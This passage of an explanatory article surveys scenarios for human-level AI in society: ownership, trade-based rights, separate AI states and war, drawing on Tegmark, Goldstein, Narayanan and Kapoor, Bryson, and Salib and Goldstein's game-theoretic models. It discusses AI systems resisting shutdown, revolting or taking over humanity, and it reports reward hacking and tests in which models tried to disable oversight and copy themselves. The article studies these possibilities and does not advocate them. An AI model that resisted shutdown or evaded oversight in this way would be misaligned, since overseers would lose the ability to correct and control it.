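# Scenarios for Integrating Human-Level AI into Society: Coexistence, Separate Machine States and Conflict

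## What the question is and how the possible outcomes are sorted

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that matches people across most kinds of work and can carry out its own long plans. No society has settled what status such systems would have. They could remain property, as software is now. They could also join human society with rights, live under their own government, or fight the people who built them. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of war have begun to work out what each outcome would require and how it might fail, and some legislatures have started to write rules on the subject.

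An artificial mind is a human-level AI system considered as a possible member of society or as a party to a conflict. Neither term implies anything about consciousness. A system could keep a contract or sabotage a power grid whether or not it feels anything, so much of the argument about trade and war doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. Some arguments for giving artificial minds rights do depend on this, because they rest on the possibility that a machine can suffer.

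### Why the human level matters

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the more common term "artificial general intelligence" for AI that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy. The systems he considers have goals that conflict with human goals, have roughly human power, and can reason strategically, meaning that they anticipate others' decisions and plan accordingly.

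Goldstein gives two reasons why an AI's goals might conflict with human goals, even though companies intend to build AI that does what its users want. First, developers train a modern AI system with a learning algorithm rather than writing a goal into it. The algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well on some measure of reward, which may not match what the designer wanted. The system may also learn a goal that fits the designer's wishes in training but departs from them in new surroundings. A system that pursues goals its makers or users do not want is called misaligned. Second, more power, autonomy and resources will help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so systems with quite different aims would all have reason to seek things that humans also want. This is known as instrumental convergence.

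Goldstein's definition therefore includes conflict, unlike the broader idea of human-level AI. A system could do most work as well as people do without wanting anything its users would refuse it. His conclusions about war apply to systems that turn out to be misaligned, and they leave open how many systems that will be.

The reason for singling out the human level is power. Systems much weaker than people might also have conflicting goals, but they would pose little risk, and nobody would need to strike a deal with them. A system vastly stronger than humanity would have no reason to strike one either. Goldstein's comparison is with people who step on ant-hills. Two sides bargain because a fight would cost both of them something, and as the gap in power widens the stronger side's cost shrinks towards nothing. Between these extremes lies a wide range in which artificial minds could do serious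 damage, through cyberattacks, chemical or biological terrorism or drones, and could suffer serious damage in return. Only in that range does each side have a selfish reason to offer the other contracts, rights or treaties. (Weaker beings may still have moral claims. People protect animals that could never threaten them.)

A group of AI systems can be much stronger than any of its members. A million copies of a system about as able as a competent engineer would make a formidable party, though no single copy exceeds the human level. Goldstein allows for this by considering a single very powerful agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, and a union, corporation or government of AI systems that differ from each other. He focuses on rough parity between the two sides, which may not last long if capabilities grow quickly.

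### What sets artificial minds apart from earlier newcomers

Societies have taken in newcomers before, including immigrants, freed slaves and, in law at least, companies. Artificial minds would differ from all of them, and a few of these differences cause most of the difficulty in finding artificial minds a legal or political place.

A company that trains one AI system can run as many copies of it as its computers allow, each with the skills of the original, whereas a country that admits an immigrant gains one person, who may in time raise children. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) forecast that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would begin to grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of it software. The forecast may be badly off, but even a far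 smaller number would disrupt any rule that counts individuals. Copying also makes identity unclear. If a system signs a contract and its operator then makes nine copies of it, it is legally unclear which of the ten owes the debt.

AI systems and humans can also think at different speeds. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds. This probably overstates the gap, because a nanosecond is closer to the time a chip needs for one elementary operation than to the time a language model needs to write a paragraph. There is still a gap, though, and courts, parliaments and notice periods are designed for parties who think at about the same pace.

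Developers can alter the AI systems they make, by retraining them or building in an off switch. A state may try to persuade an immigrant to share its values, but it cannot directly alter the immigrant's mind. Developers' control is imprecise, because training shapes goals indirectly and sometimes produces the wrong ones, but it is still enough to make some familiar tests unreliable. A worker's agreement to do a job is evidence that the job suits the worker, but an AI system's agreement is much weaker evidence if a company trained it to like the job. A vote cast by an AI system raises a similar doubt if a company can retrain the system before polling day.

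Every artificial mind would begin as somebody's property. The ownership of human beings is a grim precedent, but slaveholders did not design the people they enslaved, and a company that owns an AI system has usually paid to create it and expects a return. Any arrangement other than ownership requires either taking the system from its owner or buying it.

Finally, an artificial mind can run almost anywhere. The computers that host it may be in a different country from the people it deals with or, as Goldstein points out, in the middle of a human city. An operator with computers in two countries can move it across the border by sending a file. Tax, court jurisdiction and the right to vote all depend heavily on where a person lives, but where an artificial mind runs would mean very little.

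The company is probably the nearest precedent for a human-level AI system in society. Shareholders own it, directors can rewrite its purposes, and its founders can register it in a country where it does no business. But a court can restrain a company by fining or imprisoning the people it acts through, and a human-level AI system would have no such people.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The best-known catalogue of outcomes is the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Most involve superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Some also involve cyborgs (part human, part machine) and uploads (human minds transferred to computers). Grouping the scenarios by who ends up in charge makes them look more orderly.

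| Who holds power | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill |
| Humans | 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research, and superintelligence never arrives |
| Humans | Reversion | Society returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish |
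| AI | Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| AI | Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI promotes human happiness and hides so well that many people doubt it exists |
| AI | Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only as far as it must to prevent a second superintelligence |
| AI | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans around, who feel like animals in a zoo |
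| AI | Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humanity |
| AI | Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy heirs |
| Humans and machines together | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because all respect property rights |
| Humans and machines together | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace after abolishing property, with a guaranteed income |
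| Nobody | Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct by other means before it builds superintelligence |

Some of these placements are debatable. The gatekeeper can veto one technology but otherwise interferes as little as it can, so humans in that world still run most of their own affairs. Even so, AI holds the decisive power in half the scenarios and humans hold it in three. In two of those three, humans keep it by never building superintelligence.

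The catalogue has a more serious limit when applied to human-level AI. On Goldstein's reasoning, a superintelligence has no need to bargain, and several of the twelve futures differ mainly in what it chooses to do with people. The libertarian utopia is the only one in which humans and superintelligences live side by side under common rules, and it depends on the far stronger superintelligences continuing to respect human property. None of the twelve includes a machine state alongside human states. The scenarios also describe end points, so they offer little help with how a society gets from one arrangement to another.

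### Goldstein's three routes, and how one arrangement leads to another

Goldstein sorts the possibilities by what humanity decides to do. It may enslave AI systems and do little to bring them into existing governments. It may admit them to existing states, with partial legal protection at first and something like full human status later. Or it may set up an AI government with democratic norms, in the hope of making war less likely.

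His word "enslave" suggests that AI systems have interests that count morally. If they do not, the same arrangement is just the ownership of equipment. His argument about war does not depend on whether they have such interests, because a misaligned system that can plan ahead has a reason to escape an owner who can stop it from pursuing its goals.

The routes belong to a wider project that Goldstein calls cultural alignment. Technical alignment research tries to give an AI system the right goals, while cultural alignment takes the system's goals as given and looks for institutions under which it does better by cooperating with people than by fighting them. The choice of arrangement therefore matters a great deal to Goldstein, and he discusses courts, trade and borders where most writers on AI safety discuss training methods.

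One arrangement can also lead to another. Goldstein thinks that the enslavement of AI systems within existing states may be the most likely scenario, and that it would give them a powerful incentive to start a civil war. They would not need a government to do so, since a guerrilla campaign can do a good deal of damage with loose coordination. He notes that civil wars account for most wars and most war casualties today. States with weak political institutions are especially prone to civil war, so an AI revolt would have its best chance in one of them. If it succeeded, the rebels might found a state there, and any later war between AI and humanity could then be a larger war between states.

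He also describes a less violent path to the same outcome. AI systems might begin by going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them all, then adopt a voting system. Later they might fund police forces for their own protection and levy taxes backed by force, at which point they would effectively have a government. Very large AI corporations that looked after the interests of AI systems could end up in a similar position.

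All of this is conjecture by analogy with human groups, and the analogy is weakened by the ways artificial minds differ from people. Unlike a slaveholder, an owner could retrain an unruly system or switch it off, and a rebelling system could escape by copying itself to a computer abroad, which no slave could do. Other sequences seem just as possible. A country might grant AI systems rights early and withdraw them after a bad accident. Two neighbouring countries might also choose differently, and systems would then try to escape from the country that treats them as property to the one that grants them rights.

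### The objection that AI is a tool and will not be a party

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of all these schemes. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and criticizes both utopian and dystopian writers for treating it as something close to "a separate species". They see AI as a tool that people can and should control. If they are right, there will be nobody to free, enfranchise or make peace with, and owning AI is no more puzzling than owning a power station.

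Part of their argument is that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting firms and public bodies to adopt them each happen on a different timescale. Adoption is slow where errors have serious consequences, so they argue that the large economic effects will take decades and that people and institutions will have time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to consist increasingly of specifying tasks for AI and overseeing the results. They think market forces will mostly bring this about, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. To illustrate misalignment, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar system with something important. They class catastrophic misalignment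 as a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might turn out to be zero once people know more. Their example of such a risk is the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a related criticism in *AI as Social Technology*, arguing that writers on artificial general intelligence treat it as a kind of universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions.

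The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying a tool to predict sepsis, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It also expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to begin within two to ten years. The group argues that estimates of what AI cannot do will stop mattering after that, and it denies that control is enough without alignment.

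The adoption figures are good evidence of how fast AI is spreading, but not of whether it will become a party rather than a tool. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT is using a tool, however many other doctors do the same. Autonomy would make AI a party, and Goldstein addresses that more directly, noting that companies have said they want to build highly autonomous systems because autonomy is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor also see an ever-present temptation to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the added safety risk to hold firms back. Much of the disagreement is about whether it will, and part is about how far testing can be trusted. The paperclip robot visibly fails its test, whereas a deceptive system would pass and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering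 problem that developers can manage, partly with the help of AI.

The original essay has two limits that matter a good deal for conflict scenarios. It excludes military AI, and it does not look past the stage of AI development it describes, on the ground that nobody can usefully predict what comes after.

Their later statements keep the thesis and mark its limits more clearly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but doubts their view of risk. They replied that the two views rest on different arguments, because attackers do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, and safety therefore depends on how well society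 has prepared its defences. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still put the large effects decades away. In July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not especially worried about it. The objection is now openly conditional on there being no discontinuity, and the scenarios of rights, separate states and war are largely about what happens if there is one.

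### How near current systems are

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems met part of the definition of human-level AI. They came closest on long plans. In May, Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $900 from what it called a single prompt. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim (the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and Google released neither the code nor the logs), but they agreed that it adds to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The evidence on breadth is less favourable. AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, according to the title of an August essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's list in *At a glance*. Its subtitle says that the evidence is early and comes from two case studies. The essay covers only one field, so it doesn't show how agents compare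 with people in most other kinds of work.

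## Artificial minds as property

The law still treats AI systems like other software, however close they have come to the human level. An AI system is the property of the company that made it, not a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties. Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. According to *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), the owner may prompt, copy, constrain, modify, limit or destroy the system at will.

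The law also protects the owner's rights against everyone else. A hacker who deletes a company's AI system legally wrongs the company, which may delete the system itself without wronging anyone. The system also cannot make a binding contract. If a customer promises it computer time in return for a design, the customer can take the design and withhold the computer time. If the customer does provide the time, the owner can take it. Governments restrict what companies may do with powerful AI, but they do so to protect people.

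Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote the article with Goldstein. They call this legal position the "state of nature", meaning that the AI system itself is outside the law's protection. The label is slightly odd, because Thomas Hobbes and later philosophers used the phrase for life without government, and here government exists and sides entirely with the owner.

### The case for keeping ownership

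The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended the ownership of AI systems long before they came near the human level. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) is mainly about household robots and digital companions. Despite its title, the paper recommends servants that people own and expressly rejects owning persons. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, Bryson recalled choosing the provocative wording after earlier versions of her argument had attracted little attention.

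Much of Bryson's case is about responsibility. If a tool causes damage, the fault ordinarily lies with its operator, or with the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. She wants this to stay true however much sensing and reasoning engineers add, even in weapons. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the American privates who abused detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq while overlooking the chain of command that created the conditions there. She also gives the everyday example of an unstaffed railway station, where nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport when a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning. The railway has saved on wages, but it has also reduced its responsibility to what a machine can do. A company that could blame its AI system for a loss would be tempted to shed responsibility in the same way, on a larger scale.

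Bryson also worries about what people would give up for machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested granting the rights of agency to anything whose behaviour is best understood as intentional, because failing to recognise a sentient being would be so harmful. Bryson replies that such generosity takes time, money and attention that would otherwise go to human beings. She had reason to distrust people's instincts about machines. When she worked on a humanoid robot in the mid-1990s, well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical, even though it did not function at all.

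Bryson's position does not commit her to owning a being that can suffer. In her blog post *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, a being whose interests count in their own right. Because people will own whatever they manufacture, she argues, they should not manufacture moral subjects. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she states this as a rule that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

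Bryson's argument about responsibility still holds for human-level AI. She assumes that people determine a robot's goals, directly or indirectly, and training has turned out to be a very indirect way of doing so. But a dog's owner can be liable for a bite he never wanted, and a company can likewise be held responsible for a system whose goals it failed to control. Her rule against building moral subjects is harder to follow. Companies would have to know which traits make a system a moral subject, and then leave those traits out even when they were profitable. If a company got this wrong, the rule would offer no guidance on what it should do with the system afterwards.

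### The moral case against it

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015) begin from the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They argue that there could be AI systems with no relevant difference from human beings. Such systems would deserve about as much consideration as humans do. Since nobody may own a human being, it is hard to see how anyone could rightly own one of these systems.

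The artificial minds discussed here are systems that reason much as people do and can also feel joy and suffering, a narrower group than human-level AI.

Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social facts bear directly on moral status, that is, how a being thinks, what it feels and how it relates to others. What it is made of matters only if it affects those things. They support this with a thought experiment about a woman whose surgeons replace a damaged part of her brain with an artificial part that does exactly the same job. She keeps the same rights. If surgeons went on replacing small parts until she was wholly artificial, she would not lose her rights at any step. The argument works only if consciousness survives the replacements, which they acknowledge some people will doubt.

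Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that John Searle, Ada Lovelace and Roger Penrose were more cautious than critics who might cite them to argue that machines necessarily lack consciousness, free will or insight. Lovelace, for instance, confined her doubts to Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical computer.

The objection that AI systems are easy to copy has more force, since the systems companies build can be copied easily. If a being splits into five nearly identical ones and one of them dies ten minutes later, that seems less tragic than the death of somebody unique. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that copying could affect what people owe to an AI system, for example when somebody has to do a dangerous job, but they do not accept that AI lives are worth less in general. They imagine an eighty-year-old woman with ten years left to live and an artificial twin with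 a thousand, whose death might be the greater loss.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that the creators of a human-level AI would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own child. A company's most natural defence of owning such a system is that it made the system and paid for it, but on their view this counts against the company. Parents also spend a great deal on their children without acquiring a right to sell them.

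A company might try to avoid the problem of owning an artificial mind by building one that enjoys being owned. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn against this in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. They argue that an AI system that deserves the same consideration as a human being should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its designers might impose. They are especially worried about systems designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators.

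Their central argument is about possible systems, so a court could not use it to decide whether a particular system qualifies. Philosophers disagree about how likely such systems are. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales notes that on several prominent theories consciousness arises from certain kinds of information processing, which future AI could have for all anyone knows. He also reports the contrary view of Parisa Moosavi, who sees no reason to expect that future AI will have moral status, though she sets aside systems with the full range of human mental capacities. In the forthcoming book *Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel expects that within five to thirty years people will create AI systems that may or may not deserve rights like those of humans. In *The Full Rights Dilemma* (2023), he explains that people who treat such a system as a person may sacrifice real human interests for something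 that has no interests worth the sacrifice, while people who don't may do it a grievous wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore advise designers to avoid AI whose moral status is unclear. This brings them surprisingly close to Bryson, who would also prefer that companies never build such systems. But property law doesn't prevent a company from building one, and the company would own it.

### Ownership as a prisoner's dilemma

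Salib and Goldstein object to ownership for a different reason. They think it puts people in danger, whether or not machines ever feel anything.

The argument starts from the owner's incentives. A company wants all the value its AI system can produce, but a misaligned system spends part of its effort on a goal that is useless to the company. The company owns all the system's time and earnings, so it loses whatever the system spends on that goal. Suppose that a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent. The replacement is worth much more, so the owner will retrain the old system or switch it off, just as software companies routinely retire old versions of their products.

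Narayanan and Kapoor found it reassuring that a robot that stole paperclips would soon be shut down and redesigned. Salib and Goldstein see this as the source of the danger, because a system that can plan ahead will expect the shutdown and have a reason to resist it. If it resists, the police and the rest of the state will help the company that owns it. To be safe, the system would have to disable everyone who might intervene, which could be all of humanity. The company benefits from the shutdown, but everyone shares the risk.

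They turn this into a game with two players, humans and AIs, in the way that scholars of war treat a whole country as one player. Each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its own goal, including shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker will try to disable the other side permanently, because an opponent who recovers could strike back. To ignore the other side is simply to get on with one's own aims. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of value:

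| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is the AI's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives the AI a higher payoff whatever humans do. The payoffs are symmetrical, so attacking is also the dominant strategy for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own move. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

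The figures are based on three assumptions about war. A successful attacker takes resources that the loser would have used. Fighting destroys value, so the total falls from 6,000 in peace to 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 2,000 after a mutual one. Striking is better than being caught defending. The exact figures are arbitrary. The dilemma requires only that a side does better by attacking an unprepared opponent than in peace, better in peace than in mutual war, and better in mutual war than when caught unprepared.

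### Why legal duties would not deter an attack

Salib and Goldstein think that laws forbidding AI systems to harm people, and penalties for those that do, would achieve little while AI systems remain property. Like a person who already faces execution, a system that expects its owner to delete it is hard to deter. It already expects a payoff of zero if it does nothing, and a court cannot threaten it with anything worse.

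This assumes that good behaviour would not save the system. An owner who reliably spared obedient systems would give them something to lose, so threats would have some force. But the owner would have to keep sparing them after a better replacement became available, which would be costly. The law might therefore have to protect the systems from their owners.

### Why a right not to be harmed might fail

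Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted, permanently switched off or given new goals without their consent. A system with this right would still have no right to spend its time as it liked, and its owner could make it work continuously. The owner might also "starve" it by giving nearly all the company's computers to its successor.

In the revised game, humans either exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI either attacks or obeys:

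| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500; humans 3,500 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

With these payoffs, the rights keep the peace, though in an unpleasant way. Humans do better by exploiting the AI whether it obeys or attacks. When they exploit it, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. But humans are safe only as long as they go on exploiting the AI, because if they left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

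The peace is also fragile. The rights in effect move to the AI 1,500 of the 5,000 units that humans would otherwise have kept. The AI must receive more than 1,000 or it will fight, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they would do better to ignore it. Both conditions can hold only if there are more than 4,000 units to share. Salib and Goldstein show this by cutting the reward for a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 3,999. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no division of 3,999 satisfies both sides, so the rights cannot keep the peace.

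This shows that the rights could fail, but not how often. In Salib and Goldstein's main example they succeed, and nobody knows what the real payoffs would be. Their doubts about credibility are more troubling. Whatever these rights give to AI systems is taken from humans, so humans would always have a reason to weaken or repeal them. Humans might even grant the rights only to placate an AI system while preparing to attack it. An AI system that expected this would have a reason to strike first, and humans who realised that would have a reason to strike before it did. If AI systems were growing stronger, humans would also be tempted to attack while they could still win.

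Salib and Goldstein point to factory farming as evidence that people rarely give up much for beings that cannot demand it. But the evidence from animals is mixed, since many places have laws against cruelty. These laws suggest that protections can last where they cost little, and a ban on replacing outdated AI systems might be very expensive. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, because trade can leave both sides better off.

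### Testing the assumptions

Salib and Goldstein treat AI systems as one player because, if the first human-level system exists in millions of copies that share a goal and can coordinate, the copies will in effect act as one. They also think the first such system might draw investment away from rivals. But several companies are now competing to build these systems, and Salib and Goldstein themselves observe that AI systems serving hostile groups of people would be in conflict with each other. An AI system planning a revolt would then run the risk that another would report it.

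The two-player game also treats humanity as a single player, which leaves out conflicts among humans. In their own account, the company that shuts a system down takes the benefit and leaves most of the risk to others. It might therefore go ahead even when humanity as a whole would prefer to leave the system running. Governments could address that part of the problem by regulating the company.

Their evidence for misalignment is good but limited. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to steer a boat in a video game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In another, an AI that had learned to collect shields against monsters kept collecting them where there were no monsters. But these cases don't show that a human-level system would care nothing about what happens to people,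 which is how the payoff table represents it.

That changes the result considerably. Suppose an AI system values each unit humans receive at 0.4 of a unit of its own. If humans attack, fighting back is worth 1,400 to it (1,000 for itself and 400 for the humans' share), while submitting is worth 2,000, because humans get 5,000. It would do better to let them shut it down. It would still attack humans who left it alone, since that is worth 5,000 to it and peace only 4,200. If it valued each human unit at 0.8, peace would be worth 5,400, and it would never attack. Sharing 40 or 80 per cent of someone's goals may not work like this, and a system could be ruthless about the part it didn't share. Still, partial alignment may prevent a war even if it doesn't satisfy the owner.

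The AI must also be strong enough to fight back. Salib and Goldstein think current systems are not, because a company can switch off GPT-4 instantly. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and they also mention Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too good at exploiting security flaws to release publicly. In tests, versions of Claude and GPT-4 that learned they would be replaced tried to disable oversight and copy themselves to other computers. These attempts fall far short of a successful escape, but the theoretical model requires only a system with some chance of succeeding.

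Finally, the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They chose it partly because it describes many conflicts without government and partly because it is the hardest game to escape. That difficulty is a good reason to prepare for a prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't evidence that one will occur. If war were so destructive that even a successful surprise attack yielded only 2,500, neither side would want to disturb a peace worth 3,000 if it expected the other side to keep it. Ownership might then be stable, but an AI system would have little reason to expect peace from an owner with a better replacement ready.

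## Integration through trade: contracts, property and the right to sue

When people own an AI system, they have little to lose by replacing it, and it has little to lose by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein want to give both sides more to lose by letting AI systems trade on their own account. They would give human-level systems the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. People and AI systems could then profit from dealing with each other even if their goals differed.

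### What an enforceable contract does

The argument begins with an ordinary sale between people. A seller has goods that are worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer. If he pays her 3, each ends up with 3. Without a court, a party that cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so no sale takes place and each is left with 1. A contract removes the reward for cheating because the victim can sue. Once the cheat has paid damages and legal costs, both sides end up with 2, which is less than the 3 they get from honest dealing, so they keep their word.

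An AI system could make the same sort of bargain. It needs computing power for almost any goal, and people own the computers, so it might invent a vaccine in return for computer time to use as it likes.

Courts could not enforce a single contract in which humans and AI systems agreed not to destroy each other, though such a contract would be simpler. If an AI system broke it by disabling humanity, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it. If humans broke it by destroying the system, the claimant would be gone. A contract for a vaccine can be enforced because both the victim and the court survive a breach.

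### From small exchanges to peace

A successful surprise attack was worth 5,000 in the original game, and a single exchange is worth only 3. But an attack ends the game, while exchanges can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore arrive at these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
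| **AI trades** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI more than 5,000; humans more than 5,000 |

If AIs can make contracts, own property and sue, attacking is no longer always the best choice for either side. If humans trade, the AI does best by trading too, and vice versa. The exchanges create the extra value, so humans would have less reason to repeal these rights than to repeal a bare right not to be harmed.

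Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. The more trade is worth, the more doubt the peace can survive. If trade will bring each side 10,000 in all, an AI system should trade unless it thinks the chance of a human attack is above five in six. If trade will bring 6,000, the threshold falls to one in two. At 5,001, a chance of one in a thousand makes attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, which would make the peace robust. They also think that granting the rights would reduce the doubt by showing AI systems that humans understood the value of trade and meant to pursue it.

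Impatience is a bigger problem than they allow. They leave out discounting (counting later gains for less than earlier ones) and say that it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only if the party is patient. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. For trade to be worth more than attacking, the discount has to stay below 0.06 per cent per exchange. That allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year with one exchange a day, but only about 3 per cent with one a week. A right to trade would therefore do little for peace if AI systems seldom used it.

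The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned. A real attacker would probably keep much of its earnings, and would compare the gains from war with the gains from future trade. An AI system that expected to need people for only another thousand exchanges would expect 3,000 more from trade, so it would do better to attack at once. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace requires a game with no fixed last round. The scheme therefore depends on people having something to sell for a long time.

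### Why three rights, and which ones are left out

The right to make contracts is worth little by itself. If an AI system could not own property, a government or a private person could take whatever it earned. If it could not sue for deliberate harm, a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted his terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because they could not collect debts from someone in the Inquisition's prison.

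AI systems would also need a fair hearing in court. They might not need the right to sue for mere carelessness if they were much better than people at avoiding accidents.

Salib and Goldstein deliberately leave out some other rights. A right to self-improvement could let AI systems gain power suddenly and upset the balance that keeps the peace. Full privacy would let them develop dangerous abilities unseen. A right to reproduce could let them vastly outnumber people. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024), a short summary of the proposal, calls political rights probably unnecessary for safety, though they take no firm view in their later article.

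The three rights also make it possible for courts to punish AI systems and to fit the penalty to the offence. A court cannot deter a system that already expects deletion, but it can fine one that has savings or bar it from a line of business, as it would disbar a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AI systems from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight.

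*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AI systems a right to sue for harm would not make an off switch illegal, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's and existing law poses no substantive obstacle to switching off an AI system that has rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that operators can take a system offline temporarily without permanently harming it, which they could not do to a person. This makes a temporary shutdown much easier to justify than deletion. Since a dangerous system could copy itself abroad while lawyers prepared for a hearing, officials would probably have to switch it off first and justify the decision afterwards.

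### What research on trade and war supports

Nobody can yet study trade between humanity and artificial minds, so the evidence comes from trade among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. They also cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace.

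The trial provides the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but it measured votes rather than violence. In the comparisons between countries, some of the causation may run the other way, since countries that expect peace are more willing to depend on each other. There are also well-known exceptions. Britain and Germany were major trading partners until they went to war in 1914, and the wealth the Portuguese merchants made from trade attracted the Inquisition.

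Trade probably makes violence between people less likely, but doesn't rule it out. It is much less certain whether this carries over to AI systems, because none of the people in these studies could copy their trading partners' skills and run them on a computer.

### Comparative advantage

It may seem that people would have nothing to sell to an AI system that does everything better than they do. The usual answer is comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up in order to produce something. Suppose that an AI system can produce 100 units of research or 20 units of care in an hour, and a person can produce one unit of either:

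| | Research per hour | Care per hour | Research given up for one unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

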